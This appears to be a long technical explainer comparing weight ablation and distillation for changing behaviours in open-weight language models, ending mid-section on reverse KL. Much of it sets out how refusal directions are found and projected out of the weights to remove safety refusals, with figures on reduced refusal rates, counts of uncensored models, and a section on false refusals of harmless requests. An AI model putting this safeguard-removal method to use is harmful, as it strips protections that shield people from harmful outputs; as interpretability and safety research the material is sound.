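# Removing or adding a behaviour in a released language model: weight ablation compared with distillation

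## What can be changed in a released model

A released language model is a trained model whose weights other people can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model continues a text, and a typical chat model has several billion of them. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, points out that a company that keeps its weights private can update, restrict or withdraw its model. Once a company has published the weights, it cannot recall them, and anyone with a copy can change how the model behaves.

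Suppose someone downloads a chat model and finds its answers too long. The model answers a simple question with an introduction, five paragraphs and an offer of further help. The owner can ask for brevity in every prompt, or change the model so that it gives short answers by default. Another owner may want to remove a habit, such as praising every question before answering it.

In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion weights each, to strengthen a tendency towards short answers. They then asked each model 300 questions that call for a long explanation, with an instruction to reply very briefly. The edit reduced the mean answer length from 107.8 tokens to 60.7 (a token is a word or a piece of a word). This reduction is in addition to the effect of the instruction, and the figures do not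 show how long answers would be in ordinary conversation. A second edit, to weaken the tendency to refuse harmful requests, reduced the mean refusal rate on 100 such requests from 0.90 to 0.06.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of neural network that generates text one token at a time. The software splits the prompt into tokens, and the model uses a table called the token embedding to convert each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which mainly moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary to calculate each token's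 probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. They differ from one prompt to the next, whereas the weights stay the same.

Neither module in a layer overwrites the vector that it receives. Each reads the vector, computes an update and adds it on. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write it out as a sum:

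residual stream after layer *L* = token embedding + all attention outputs up to *L* + all MLP outputs up to *L*

The formula leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step between the modules. Barez and colleagues note that for any one input this step mostly reweights the terms, so treating them as a sum is still accurate enough for analysis.

Each term in the sum enters the stream through a weight matrix. A module computes intermediate values *z*, multiplies them by its last matrix *W*, and adds the product *Wz* to the stream. Glass and colleagues list the matrices that typically do this: the token embedding, the output matrix of each attention module and the down-projection of each MLP (so called because it shortens a list of numbers to the length of the stream). These are the model's output matrices, and a standard model with 32 layers has 65 of them, one embedding and two for each layer.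 Apart from small constant terms in some designs, everything in the residual stream enters through these matrices, so an editor who wants to control what later layers can receive starts with them.

### What it means for a behaviour to lie along a direction

A vector of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs with shared features lie near one another in this space, and that many directions correspond to features that help the model predict the next token. A direction is a vector *d* of length one. The component of an activation along *d* is how much of *d* the activation contains. To find it, we multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the results. For example, in a stream of two numbers, the activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6,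 0.8).

A behaviour lies along a direction if the component of the model's activations along that direction both predicts the behaviour and affects it. For answer length, the component would be high before a short answer and low before a long one, and changing it would change the length of the answer. Glass and colleagues looked for such a direction by running each model on prompts that call for short answers and on prompts that call for long ones, averaging the activations for each group, and subtracting one average from the other.

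A behaviour may not correspond to a single neuron, that is, to one entry of the list. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The residual stream also has no operation that singles out individual entries, so a feature can point in any direction in the space.

The idea that behaviours lie along directions is an empirical claim called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of its appeal to a 2013 finding about word vectors: "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a network represents every feature as a direction, from a weak version, in which it represents some features that way.

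The weak version has a good deal of support. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, and have changed a model's output by moving its activations along them. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reviews similar findings for response style and for the length of a model's reasoning. Reasoning length is the property most similar to brevity in this literature.

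The evidence goes against the strong version. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) searches for features that need more than one dimension. The best-known examples from this line of work are the days of the week and the months of the year, which some models arrange in a circle. Lee and colleagues also list numbers, which are arranged on a spiral, and relations for which researchers found no linear pattern. In the models studied, the link from a company to its chief executive had no such pattern, although the link from a country to its capital, a pair that often occurs together in text, did. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but still defends linear methods for the features that they fit.

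Whether researchers find a direction also depends on how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. When they used a linear test to read each piece's colour, black or white, from the activations, accuracy was only 62 to 75%. It rose to 99% when they tested instead whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A failed search for a brevity direction may therefore mean that the model organises length in some other way, for instance by how much detail the question seems to need.

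Studies disagree about how many directions control refusal, the most thoroughly studied behaviour. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found that one direction was enough both to induce and to suppress the refusals that come from safety training in the two models they tested, and that several different directions worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, such as when the prompt orders the model to turn down harmless questions, five directions together were not enough. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that a single direction was not enough even for safety refusals in models of 8 billion weights or more. Size alone cannot explain the disagreement, since one of Wang and colleagues' models is that large. The two studies used different series of models, and Lee and colleagues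 warn that a linear result for one model is not guaranteed to hold for another with different training data or a different architecture.

An owner who finds a direction that controls a habit can use it to change the habit, but other parts of the model may also help produce it. Barez and colleagues make this point about refusal. There is also no agreed explanation of why such interventions work. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes a theory, but acknowledges that the precise reason is unclear.

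### The prompt, the activations and the weights

The owner of the long-winded model can change its behaviour in three places. The easiest to change is the prompt. An instruction to answer in two sentences works in any program that runs the model, and anyone can read and revise it. But the instruction takes up space in the context window in every conversation, and its effect ends when somebody leaves it out.

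A second option is to change the activations while the model runs, which researchers call activation steering. *Belief Dynamics* gives a general form in which the software replaces an activation *v* with *v* + *m*·*d*, where *d* is the steering direction and *m* sets the strength of the change. The weights stay the same, so switching the code off restores the original model, and anyone who receives only the weights file gets the original behaviour.

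Changing the weights puts the new behaviour into the checkpoint, the complete file from which a program loads the model, so users need neither an instruction nor extra code. They cannot simply switch the change off, and the reliable way to undo it is to restore a copy of the original file. The three kinds of intervention can also be combined. In the brevity test of Glass and colleagues, an edit to the weights further shortened answers that an instruction had already shortened.

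There are two main ways to change the weights for this purpose:

- **Ablation** removes the component along a chosen direction *d* from the model's residual stream. In its permanent form it is a calculation on the output matrices, a projection that needs no training and after which these matrices no longer write anything along *d*.
- **Distillation** trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs or the output probabilities of another, the teacher, which already shows the wanted behaviour. To teach brevity, the teacher can be the same model with an instruction to be brief in its prompt, an instruction that the student does not see.

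The words "distillation" and "ablation" both have wider uses. *Guardrails Under Test* describes distillation as a way to compress a large model into a smaller one. That is its most familiar commercial purpose, but the teacher and student can also be the same size. The brevity edit of Glass and colleagues used amplification, a close relative of ablation that multiplies the component along a direction instead of removing it.

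### Suppressing a behaviour without deleting a capability

A behaviour is a tendency in a model's output, while a capability is something the model can do given the right input. *Guardrails Under Test* describes this distinction in terms of risk, with capability setting the upper limit on what a model could provide and disposition determining how much of that a user gets. The distinction also applies to harmless behaviours, since a model with a strong tendency towards two-sentence answers may still be able to write an essay. Similarly, a model that stops refusing does not learn new facts by doing so.

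Direct evidence shows that a suppressed behaviour can remain easy to restore. After ablating refusal, Glass and colleagues trained their models further on a general set of instructions and answers, about 0.1% of which they estimate were refusals. The mean refusal rate rose from 0.06 back to 0.61. Yet across all their experiments, further training reversed on average only 0.4% of the edits' changes to the weights. They conclude that training had worked around the edit. So few refusals would be unlikely to restore the behaviour if the edit had deleted the ability to refuse.

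The distinction also limits what an owner can hope to add. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared activation steering with prompting across many behaviours. Steering matched or exceeded prompting for personality traits and similar dispositions, but did much worse at imitating public figures, which depends on knowledge. Average coherence scores were also much lower under steering (49.3) than under prompting (about 88). The paper concludes that steering is unsuitable for knowledge-heavy role-play and for precise formatting. These findings suggest that an owner could reasonably try to add a general preference for short answers, but probably not a rule that every answer must have exactly fifty words. The results concern changes at run time, and editing the weights may work better or worse.

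Making sure that a model cannot do something is harder than removing or adding a behaviour. As Barez and colleagues observe, tests of a model's outputs can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. For example, a thousand short answers in a row show that a model has a strong tendency to answer briefly, but not that it is unable to give a long answer.

### How common changed models have become

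Comparing editing with training matters in practice because many people already use models changed in one of these ways. The available counts cover only the removal of refusals, popularly called "abliteration" (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration"), and not changes of style such as brevity.

NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, listed over 6,000 ablated models, up from about 600 in 2024 (*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, WXXI News). A university research consortium cited in the story found that ablated models on the site outnumber those that lost their safeguards by other methods. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that more than 6,500 models had tags marking them as ablated or uncensored in July 2026, but does not say who counted them.

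10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. It covers models and datasets that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and counts 12,360 entries connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, only 3,471 were original altered models; 8,164 were compressed copies of altered models, and the rest were merged models and datasets. People published about 89 originals a month before November 2025, when software that automates the procedure came into use, and about 338 a month afterwards.

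These totals measure different things. 10a Labs included models altered by further training as well as by ablation, and for 21% of the originals the published description does not indicate which technique was used. A language model sorted the entries, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. Stokel-Walker's figure depends on the tags that uploaders choose to write. Both NPR's and 10a Labs' figures show steep growth, which is more certain than any single total.

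Other people, most of whom had not altered any models themselves, made an average of 2.4 compressed copies of each altered model, in formats that run on ordinary computers. The copies kept the altered behaviour because the change was in the weights, whereas a steering program or a prompt would have had to be distributed separately. 10a Labs also found that the number of new applications followed the supply of these ready-to-run copies more closely than the number of models uploaded.

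## How ablation removes a direction from the weights

To ablate a behaviour, an editor measures its direction by running the model on contrasting prompts, then changes the output matrices so that they no longer add anything along that direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) introduced this weight edit.

### Measuring the direction

To find the brevity direction, Glass and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the end of each prompt, where the model is about to begin its answer. The difference between the averages for the brief-answer and long-answer prompts is a vector *v*, and dividing *v* by its own length gives the direction *d*:

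*v* = (mean activation for brief prompts) − (mean activation for long prompts)

*d* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

Researchers call this technique difference of means. For example, if the residual stream had only two numbers, and the brief prompts averaged (4, 5) and the long ones (1, 1), then *v* would be (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length would be √(9 + 16) = 5, and dividing *v* by that length would give *d* = (0.6, 0.8).

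Averaging helps because most of what distinguishes one prompt from another, such as its topic, occurs in both groups and roughly cancels out. Any systematic difference between the groups remains, including differences the editor didn't intend. In the brevity case, one group contains an explicit formatting instruction, so *v* may partly reflect the presence of an instruction. For the same reason, Arditi and colleagues caution that their "refusal direction" could represent a concept such as harm or danger, or might have no simple meaning at all.

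In *WAQS*, Zhu and Khalili (2026) work out when the difference of means is the right choice, assuming that each group's activations form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. It is right if both clouds spread equally in all directions. If both have the same uneven spread, a better direction is Σ⁻¹*v*, where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the spread. This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. If the two clouds have different shapes, the best direction changes from one activation to the next, so no fixed *d* is best for all of them.

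The calculation gives a candidate direction for every layer, and the editor has to test them to choose one. Arditi and colleagues compared candidates by their effect on refusal and by how little they changed the model's other outputs.

### Projecting it out of an activation

Once *d* is known, removing its component from an activation *h* takes one line:

*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*)

The component *d*ᵀ*h* is a single number. Multiplying *d* by that number gives the part of *h* that points along *d*, which the formula then subtracts. For *h* = (2, 1) and *d* = (0.6, 0.8), the component is 2.0, the part along *d* is (1.2, 1.6), and *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new component is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The part of *h* at right angles to *d* doesn't change, and applying the formula a second time has no further effect. Replacing *d* with −*d* gives the same result because the two minus signs cancel.

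Run-time ablation applies this formula to the token embedding and again after every attention module and MLP, at every token position. Applying it once would not be enough, because any later module could add the component back.

### Moving the projection into the weights

The same removal is possible without extra code at run time. Projecting a module's contribution to the stream, *Wz*, gives

*Wz* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*Wz*) = (*W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*)*z*

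The bracket on the right does not depend on the prompt, so the editor can calculate it once and store the result in the checkpoint in place of *W*:

*W*′ = *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W*

Suppose that *W* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and that *z* = (1, 1). The unedited module writes *Wz* = (2, 1), which has a component of 2.0 along *d* = (0.6, 0.8). The edit then goes as follows:

1. *d*ᵀ*W* = (0.6, 1.4). These numbers show how much each column of *W* contributes along *d*.
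2. *dd*ᵀ*W* has the rows (0.36, 0.84) and (0.48, 1.12).
3. Subtracting this from *W* gives *W*′, with the rows (0.64, 0.16) and (−0.48, −0.12).
4. *W*′*z* = (0.8, −0.6), the same vector that the run-time formula produced from (2, 1).

Both columns of *W*′ are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to *d*, so no choice of *z* can make this module write along *d*. The edit removes one of the dimensions the module can write in, leaving one in this example and 3,999 in a stream of 4,000 numbers. Arditi and colleagues call this edit weight orthogonalisation.

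Zhu and Khalili state the general rule that any change to a layer's output that multiplies it by a matrix and adds a constant can be built exactly into that layer's weights and bias (the bias is a constant vector that the layer adds to its output). Ablation is the case in which the matrix is *I* − *dd*ᵀ, with *I* the identity matrix, and the constant is zero. Most correspondences between editing weights and editing activations are less exact. For example, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives one that covers a much wider class of weight updates, but it is a first-order approximation and may fail when the changes are large.

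### Why the two versions agree

The calculation so far covers one module. A model has dozens, and each processes a stream that earlier modules have changed, so we need a further argument to show that the run-time and weight versions agree throughout. Arditi and colleagues prove the central step in an appendix, and induction extends it to the whole model.

Let *P* = *I* − *dd*ᵀ. Then *Ph* is *h* without its component along *d*, and *PW* = *W*′. Let *x* be the residual stream at some point in the model.

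The run-time version looks up a token's embedding and removes its component along *d*. The vectors in the edited model's embedding table already lack that component, so both versions start with the same *x*.

Now suppose that the two versions agree up to some module, at every token position, and that *x* has no component along *d*. The module receives the same input in both, so it computes the same *z*. The run-time version adds *Wz* and projects the total:

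*P*(*x* + *Wz*) = *Px* + *PWz* = *x* + *W*′*z*

The last step uses *Px* = *x*, which holds because *x* has no component to remove. The edited model adds *W*′*z* directly, which gives the same sum. This sum again has no component along *d*, so the same argument applies to each later module through the last layer. The two versions therefore assign the same probability to every possible next token, apart from rounding errors. Arditi and colleagues rely on this equivalence when they use their run-time results to describe the edited models.

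### When they no longer agree

The proof requires the editor to remove the same direction throughout the model, remove it completely, and edit everything that writes into the stream. It also requires that nothing further processes the result of an output matrix before it reaches the stream. Biases also write into the stream, so where a module adds a bias *b*, the editor has to replace it with *b* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*b*). Many models have no biases. *OLMo* (2024), the technical report on an openly released model, explains that its design leaves them out, as LLaMA and PaLM do.

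If an editor uses a different direction for each layer, the step *Px* = *x* is no longer guaranteed to hold. Suppose the first module leaves (0.8, −0.6) in the stream, and the editor ablates the direction (1, 0) at the second module. Run-time ablation projects the whole stream, which removes the 0.8. Editing the second module's matrix only stops that module from writing along (1, 0), so the 0.8 remains.

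Partial strength causes a similar mismatch. To weaken a behaviour without removing it, an editor can use *W* − *a*(*dd*ᵀ*W*), with *a* between 0 and 1. If *a* = 0.5 and the first module would normally write a component of 1 along *d*, the edited module writes 0.5, which stays in the stream. If the run-time software instead halves the whole stream's component along *d* after each module, only about 0.001 of the original is left after ten modules. Glass and colleagues used partial strengths for refusal in two of their five models, and derived the formula for a single module's contribution, where it is exact. The edit is still usable, but its effect can't be predicted from a run-time experiment that applies the same *a* at every module.

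An unedited module that writes to the stream puts the component back. If such a module adds (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.6), the stream becomes (1.8, −0.6), and its component along *d* = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 again. These modules are easiest to miss in a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces the single MLP in each layer with many alternatives, called experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Every expert has its own down-projection, so a 32-layer model with 64 experts in each layer would have 2,081 output matrices instead of 65. The model takes a weighted sum of the chosen experts' outputs. Removing the component from each output also removes it from the sum, so the edit is still exact if it includes every expert. If the editor skips one, the component returns only for tokens that the model sends to that expert, so a short test could easily miss it.

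Normalisation layers can also interfere with ablation, depending on where they are. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) explains that the original transformer normalised the stream after each addition, whereas most newer models normalise only the copy that a module reads. Normalising only the copy suits ablation because the stream remains a plain sum. But some recent models normalise a module's output before adding it to the stream. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes one such model, whose developers chose this design because it made training more stable.

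The normalisation in OLMo 2, RMSNorm, rescales a vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by its own learned factor. These factors can change the vector's direction. If the edited matrix produces (0.8, −0.6) and the factors are 1 and 2, the result is proportional to (0.8, −1.2), which again has a component along *d*. Even with equal factors the two versions would differ, because the rescaling enlarges what remains after the edit.

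In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), adding up the contributions of OLMo's attention heads without accounting for this normalisation layer gave a total 3.05 times the correct value. Accounting for the layer brought the ratio to 0.9999. For Llama 3.1, which has no such layer, the ratio was 1.0008 without any correction.

The normalisation layer cannot absorb the projection either. Each of its learned factors scales a single entry, and Zhu and Khalili show that these factors can absorb only changes that act on each entry separately. A projection normally mixes entries. For example, when *d* = (0.6, 0.8), *P* has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). For models of this design, a successful run-time experiment does not show what the edited weights will do, so the edited model needs to be tested separately.

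### The evidence from refusal

Difference of means and projection were both in use before 2024. Arditi and colleagues showed that the two methods together were enough to control an important behaviour in 13 chat models from five series, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They found a direction in each model by contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones.

The direction is a difference between two averages, so it might accompany refusal without causing it. Arditi and colleagues tested this by removing the direction and by adding it. The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but far fewer after the researchers ablated the direction. When the researchers added the vector *v* to the activations on 100 harmless requests, which the models normally answered, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that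 yoga could be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

Some nonsense strings, when appended to a harmful request, cause chat models to answer it. In the smallest model tested, one such string reduced the component along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, while random strings of the same length left it high. This would be expected if the model itself uses the direction, but the test covered only one string in one model.

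Other results from the same study suggest that the direction does not fully determine refusal. Without a system prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of 159 harmful requests. With its default system prompt, a standing instruction that included safety guidelines, it complied with 22.6%, so the prompt restored much of the refusal that the edit had removed. The edited Qwen 7B complied with at least three-quarters of the requests in both conditions, and giving two edited Qwen models the Llama 2 prompt made little difference. The researchers have no full explanation for this difference between the Llama and Qwen models.

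Refusals are also harder to count than they seem. Arditi and colleagues searched answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether an answer was harmful. The two measures sometimes disagreed. When asked for proof that the Earth is flat, an edited model used none of the phrases but explained that the Earth is round.

Later researchers have used ablation as a measuring instrument. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) calculates how much of a model's refusal depends on its refusal direction:

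dependence = 1 − (refusal rate after ablation / refusal rate before)

Glass and colleagues found mean rates of 0.90 before their edits and 0.06 after, which give a dependence of 0.93. The paper uses this measure because the vector's length and angle show how the direction has shifted during training, but not whether the model still relies on it.

Arditi and colleagues present their work as proof that such a direction exists, and expect there are better ways to find it. They warn that the result may not hold for untested models, especially larger ones. Later researchers have questioned the method's simplifying assumptions that a component of zero means the behaviour is absent and that one direction is enough.

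### Where zero lies

Ablation sets the component along *d* to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that this component is not necessarily zero when a behaviour is absent.

In the invented brevity example, the brief prompts averaged (4, 5), a component of 6.4 along *d*, and the long prompts averaged (1, 1), a component of 1.4. Suppose that an owner finds a model too terse and ablates *d*. The component becomes 0 for every prompt, which removes the tendency to brevity but overshoots, because 0 is below even the long prompts' average of 1.4. Another owner, whose model is too long-winded, might reverse the labels and try to ablate "length". Because *d* and −*d* give the same projection, this owner would make the same edit and probably get even longer answers. Comparing the two mean components with zero before editing would reveal the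 problem.

Marshall and colleagues correct the formula by putting back a typical value for activations without the behaviour:

*h*′ = *h* − *d*(*d*ᵀ*h*) + *d*(*d*ᵀ*m*)

Here *m* is the mean activation over prompts that do not elicit the behaviour. For the terse model, *m* = (1, 1), so the component ends at 1.4 instead of 0. A linear function plus a constant is called affine, hence the paper's title. Zhu and Khalili's rule also covers this case, so the correction can be built into the weights if there is a bias to hold the constant.

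Marshall and colleagues tested the idea at run time on refusal in ten models. They applied the correction and added a chosen multiple of *v*, so that a multiple of 0 should always produce an answer and a multiple of 1 should always produce a refusal. This nearly worked in Llama 3 8B for both harmful and harmless requests. When they added a multiple of *v* without the correction, the outcome also depended on the request. In some models, none of the methods fully determined whether the model refused.

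The most striking result came from an RWKV model, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from token to token instead of looking back at earlier tokens as a transformer does. Plain ablation reduced its output to strings of numbers and fragments of words, but with the correction it wrote coherent text. This is one model of an unusual type, and the 13 transformers that Arditi and colleagues edited stayed coherent without the correction. For refusal in ordinary chat models, zero therefore seems a tolerable approximation to "no refusal". These results don't show that the same is true for brevity, which every answer has to some degree.

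### More than one direction

Difference of means gives only one vector per layer and token position, so it cannot show whether other vectors would work just as well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for refusal directions by optimisation. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step until adding it produced refusals and ablating it removed them while leaving answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged.

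They then searched for whole regions in which every direction has these properties. These regions are cones, each made up of all the sums of non-negative multiples of a few basis vectors. In all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 series, they found cones with up to five dimensions. Some directions in the larger cones worked poorly. Within the Qwen series, the bigger models supported cones with more dimensions.

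The directions in a five-dimensional refusal cone might all feed into the same mechanism, so the cone does not by itself prove that the model has five separate ones. Two directions can also be perpendicular without acting independently. Ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the model, but can change it in later layers because those layers are nonlinear. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, the component along a perpendicular one became weaker in later layers.

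Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, counting two directions as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other's presence unchanged in every layer. Several refusal directions passed. In the 2-billion-weight Gemma model, ablating several of them together had a larger effect than ablating one, although the gains levelled off. Combining difference-of-means vectors from different layers did not increase the effect. These results are good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, at least in that model. The researchers acknowledge that their search may have missed other kinds of mechanism, because they optimised every direction towards the same target responses.

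These findings are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues, because one direction can be enough to control a behaviour even if others can too. Wang, Miehling and colleagues also found this in 2026 for refusals that come from safety training. Removing several directions requires little extra mathematics. If *D* is a matrix whose columns are directions of length one at right angles to each other, the edit becomes *W*′ = *W* − *DD*ᵀ*W*, and the proof above still holds.

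An editor who removes several directions one at a time has to convert them into a perpendicular set first, because removing one direction can otherwise bring back part of another. For example, removing (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 1) leaves (0.8, −0.6). Removing (1, 0) from that result leaves (0, −0.6), which again has a component of −0.48 along the first direction.

An ordinary chat model has to settle on a refusal or an answer as it begins to reply, but a model that reasons at length before answering may do so at any point in its reasoning, which presents a different difficulty. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four reasoning models 1,946 requests, generated five passages of reasoning for each, and sampled five answers from each passage. Answers based on the same passage varied much less than answers to the same request, so the reasoning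 helped determine whether the model refused.

Ablating a difference-of-means direction made all four reasoning models more likely to comply with harmful requests. But it worked less reliably and damaged other abilities more than in chat models without reasoning. The paper concludes that a single direction does not separate refusal from general capability as cleanly in reasoning models. These models have become common since 2024, so the results for the original 13 models may not apply to newer ones.

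### Reducing refusals of harmless requests

Ablation can also correct overcaution. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, tried to remove these false refusals without making the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

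Difference of means gives a vector for true refusal, *r*, by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless requests from its mean activation on harmful ones. The same method gives a vector for false refusal, *w*, by subtracting the mean for ordinary requests from the mean for alarming but harmless ones. Ablating *w* from Llama 2 7B ended the false refusals, but compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.3% to 46.1%. The two vectors overlapped, so removing *w* also removed part of *r*.

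The solution was to apply the projection to the vector itself before using it on the model. With *r* scaled to length one,

*w*′ = *w* − λ*r*(*r*ᵀ*w*)

When λ = 1, *w*′ is at right angles to *r*. Ablating this vector from Llama 2 7B raised compliance with the alarming but harmless requests from 14.8% to 65.6%, while compliance with harmful ones was 3.1%. In the paper's main results, where a classifier judged the answers to harmful requests, the figure for the same model was slightly worse, at 5.4%. These are the main results for all five models:

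| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered: before, after | Harmful requests answered: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 60.9%, 74.2% | 3.2%, 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.3%, 47.6% | 3.1%, 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.8%, 65.6% | 1.6%, 5.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.5%, 26.7% | 1.6%, 2.3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.7%, 30.5% | 2.3%, 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but the harmless requests in the table come from the same collection that supplied the vector. On another collection, OKTest, no model gained more than six percentage points, and two became very slightly worse. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least three points in two models. The test had only 128 harmful requests, so the smaller changes amount to one or two answers.

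Choosing λ below 1 removes less of the overlap and makes the model more permissive. Wang, Hu and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. At λ = 1 the model refused. At a lower value it agreed to help but warned that decapitation could harm the health of the fish, and at a still lower value it gave ordinary kitchen instructions. Compliance with harmful requests also rose as λ fell, quickly in three of the models and much more slowly in Llama 2 13B, whose two vectors seem to have overlapped less from the start. Even at λ = 1, some true refusals disappeared along with the false ones. This may be because perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues found.

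## How distillation instils a behaviour

Unlike ablation, distillation works from a model's outputs, so the owner does not have to know where in the model the behaviour lies. For the long-winded chat model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a teacher that gives short answers.
2. Collect a varied set of prompts, generate answers to them and discard the bad ones.
3. Train the student to match the teacher on these prompts, without the instruction or other aid that made the teacher brief.
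4. Test the student on prompts kept out of the training.

### Choosing a teacher

The most convenient teacher is often the student model itself, given an instruction that only the teacher sees. This method, called context distillation, requires a model that can already be brief when asked. *CRISP* (2026) uses it to shorten the long reasoning that some models produce before answering. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) replaces the written instruction with a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors tuned for the task, and discards the soft prompt after training.

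A larger model can also be the teacher. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) relies on the observation that larger models in a family tend to reason more concisely than smaller ones. The small model writes a solution, the large one condenses it, and the small model trains on the condensed version. Using a different model as the teacher may give the student abilities it lacks, but it may also pass on unintended traits.

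The third option is to steer the teacher's activations while it generates. *CRISP* mentions an earlier method, S3-CoT, that steers a model towards brevity in this way to produce short solutions for training. Distillation can therefore make a run-time change permanent, so the owner needs the steering code only while generating the training data.

### Generating and filtering the answers

The choice of prompts affects where the student shows the new behaviour. Snell, Klein and Zhong explain in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) that the prompts can come from a simple rule, a pool of unlabelled text or a language model. In their method, the teacher's prompt contains detailed instructions and examples, while the student's contains little more than the question. A separate function extracts the part of the teacher's output that the student should reproduce, such as the final answer without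 the working.

When the behaviour being taught is brevity, the main risk is that short answers leave out something important. SEER, another method that *CRISP* reviews, generates many solutions to each problem and keeps the shortest correct one. This works for mathematics, where a program can check the result, but for ordinary conversation the owner needs another check, such as a second model that compares each short answer with a long one.

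Filtering matters most when the student is trained on the teacher's finished answers. In several newer methods, the student generates the answers and the teacher only assigns probabilities to the tokens, so there are no teacher answers to filter.

### What the training rewards

A loss is a number that measures how far the student is from the goal, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Suppose someone has asked for the capital of Australia, and the answer so far reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra." To keep the arithmetic short, assume only three tokens can come next: a marker that ends the answer, "It", which starts another sentence about the city, or "Would", which starts an offer of further help. The table gives invented probabilities for a teacher told to be brief, for the untrained student, and for two students, A and B, that training might produce.

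| Model | End | "It" | "Would" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Untrained student | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Student A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Student B | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The simplest loss is **cross-entropy on the teacher's text**. If *S*(*y*) is the probability the student gives to the token *y* that the teacher wrote, the loss is −log *S*(*y*). If the teacher stopped here, the untrained student's loss is −log 0.10 = 2.30 (natural logarithm), and training makes stopping more likely. If the teacher instead wrote "It", the loss is −log 0.60 = 0.51, and training makes "It" more likely, although the student already overuses it. Training reliably moves the student towards the teacher only when the loss is averaged over many answers.

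**Forward KL** avoids this noise by using all the teacher's probabilities, *T*(*y*), at once:

forward KL = sum over all tokens of *T*(*y*) log(*T*(*y*)/*S*(*y*))

For the untrained student, the forward KL is 0.80 log(0.80/0.10) + 0.15 log(0.15/0.60) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.30) = 1.37. The average cross-entropy would be 1.98. The difference of 0.61 is the teacher's uncertainty, which the student cannot affect, so *KDRL* (2025) treats training on teacher text as equivalent to minimising forward KL. Using the full probabilities takes a lot of memory because a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Snell and colleagues approximated the probabilities with 100 sampled tokens per position.

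**Reverse KL** exchanges the roles of the two models:

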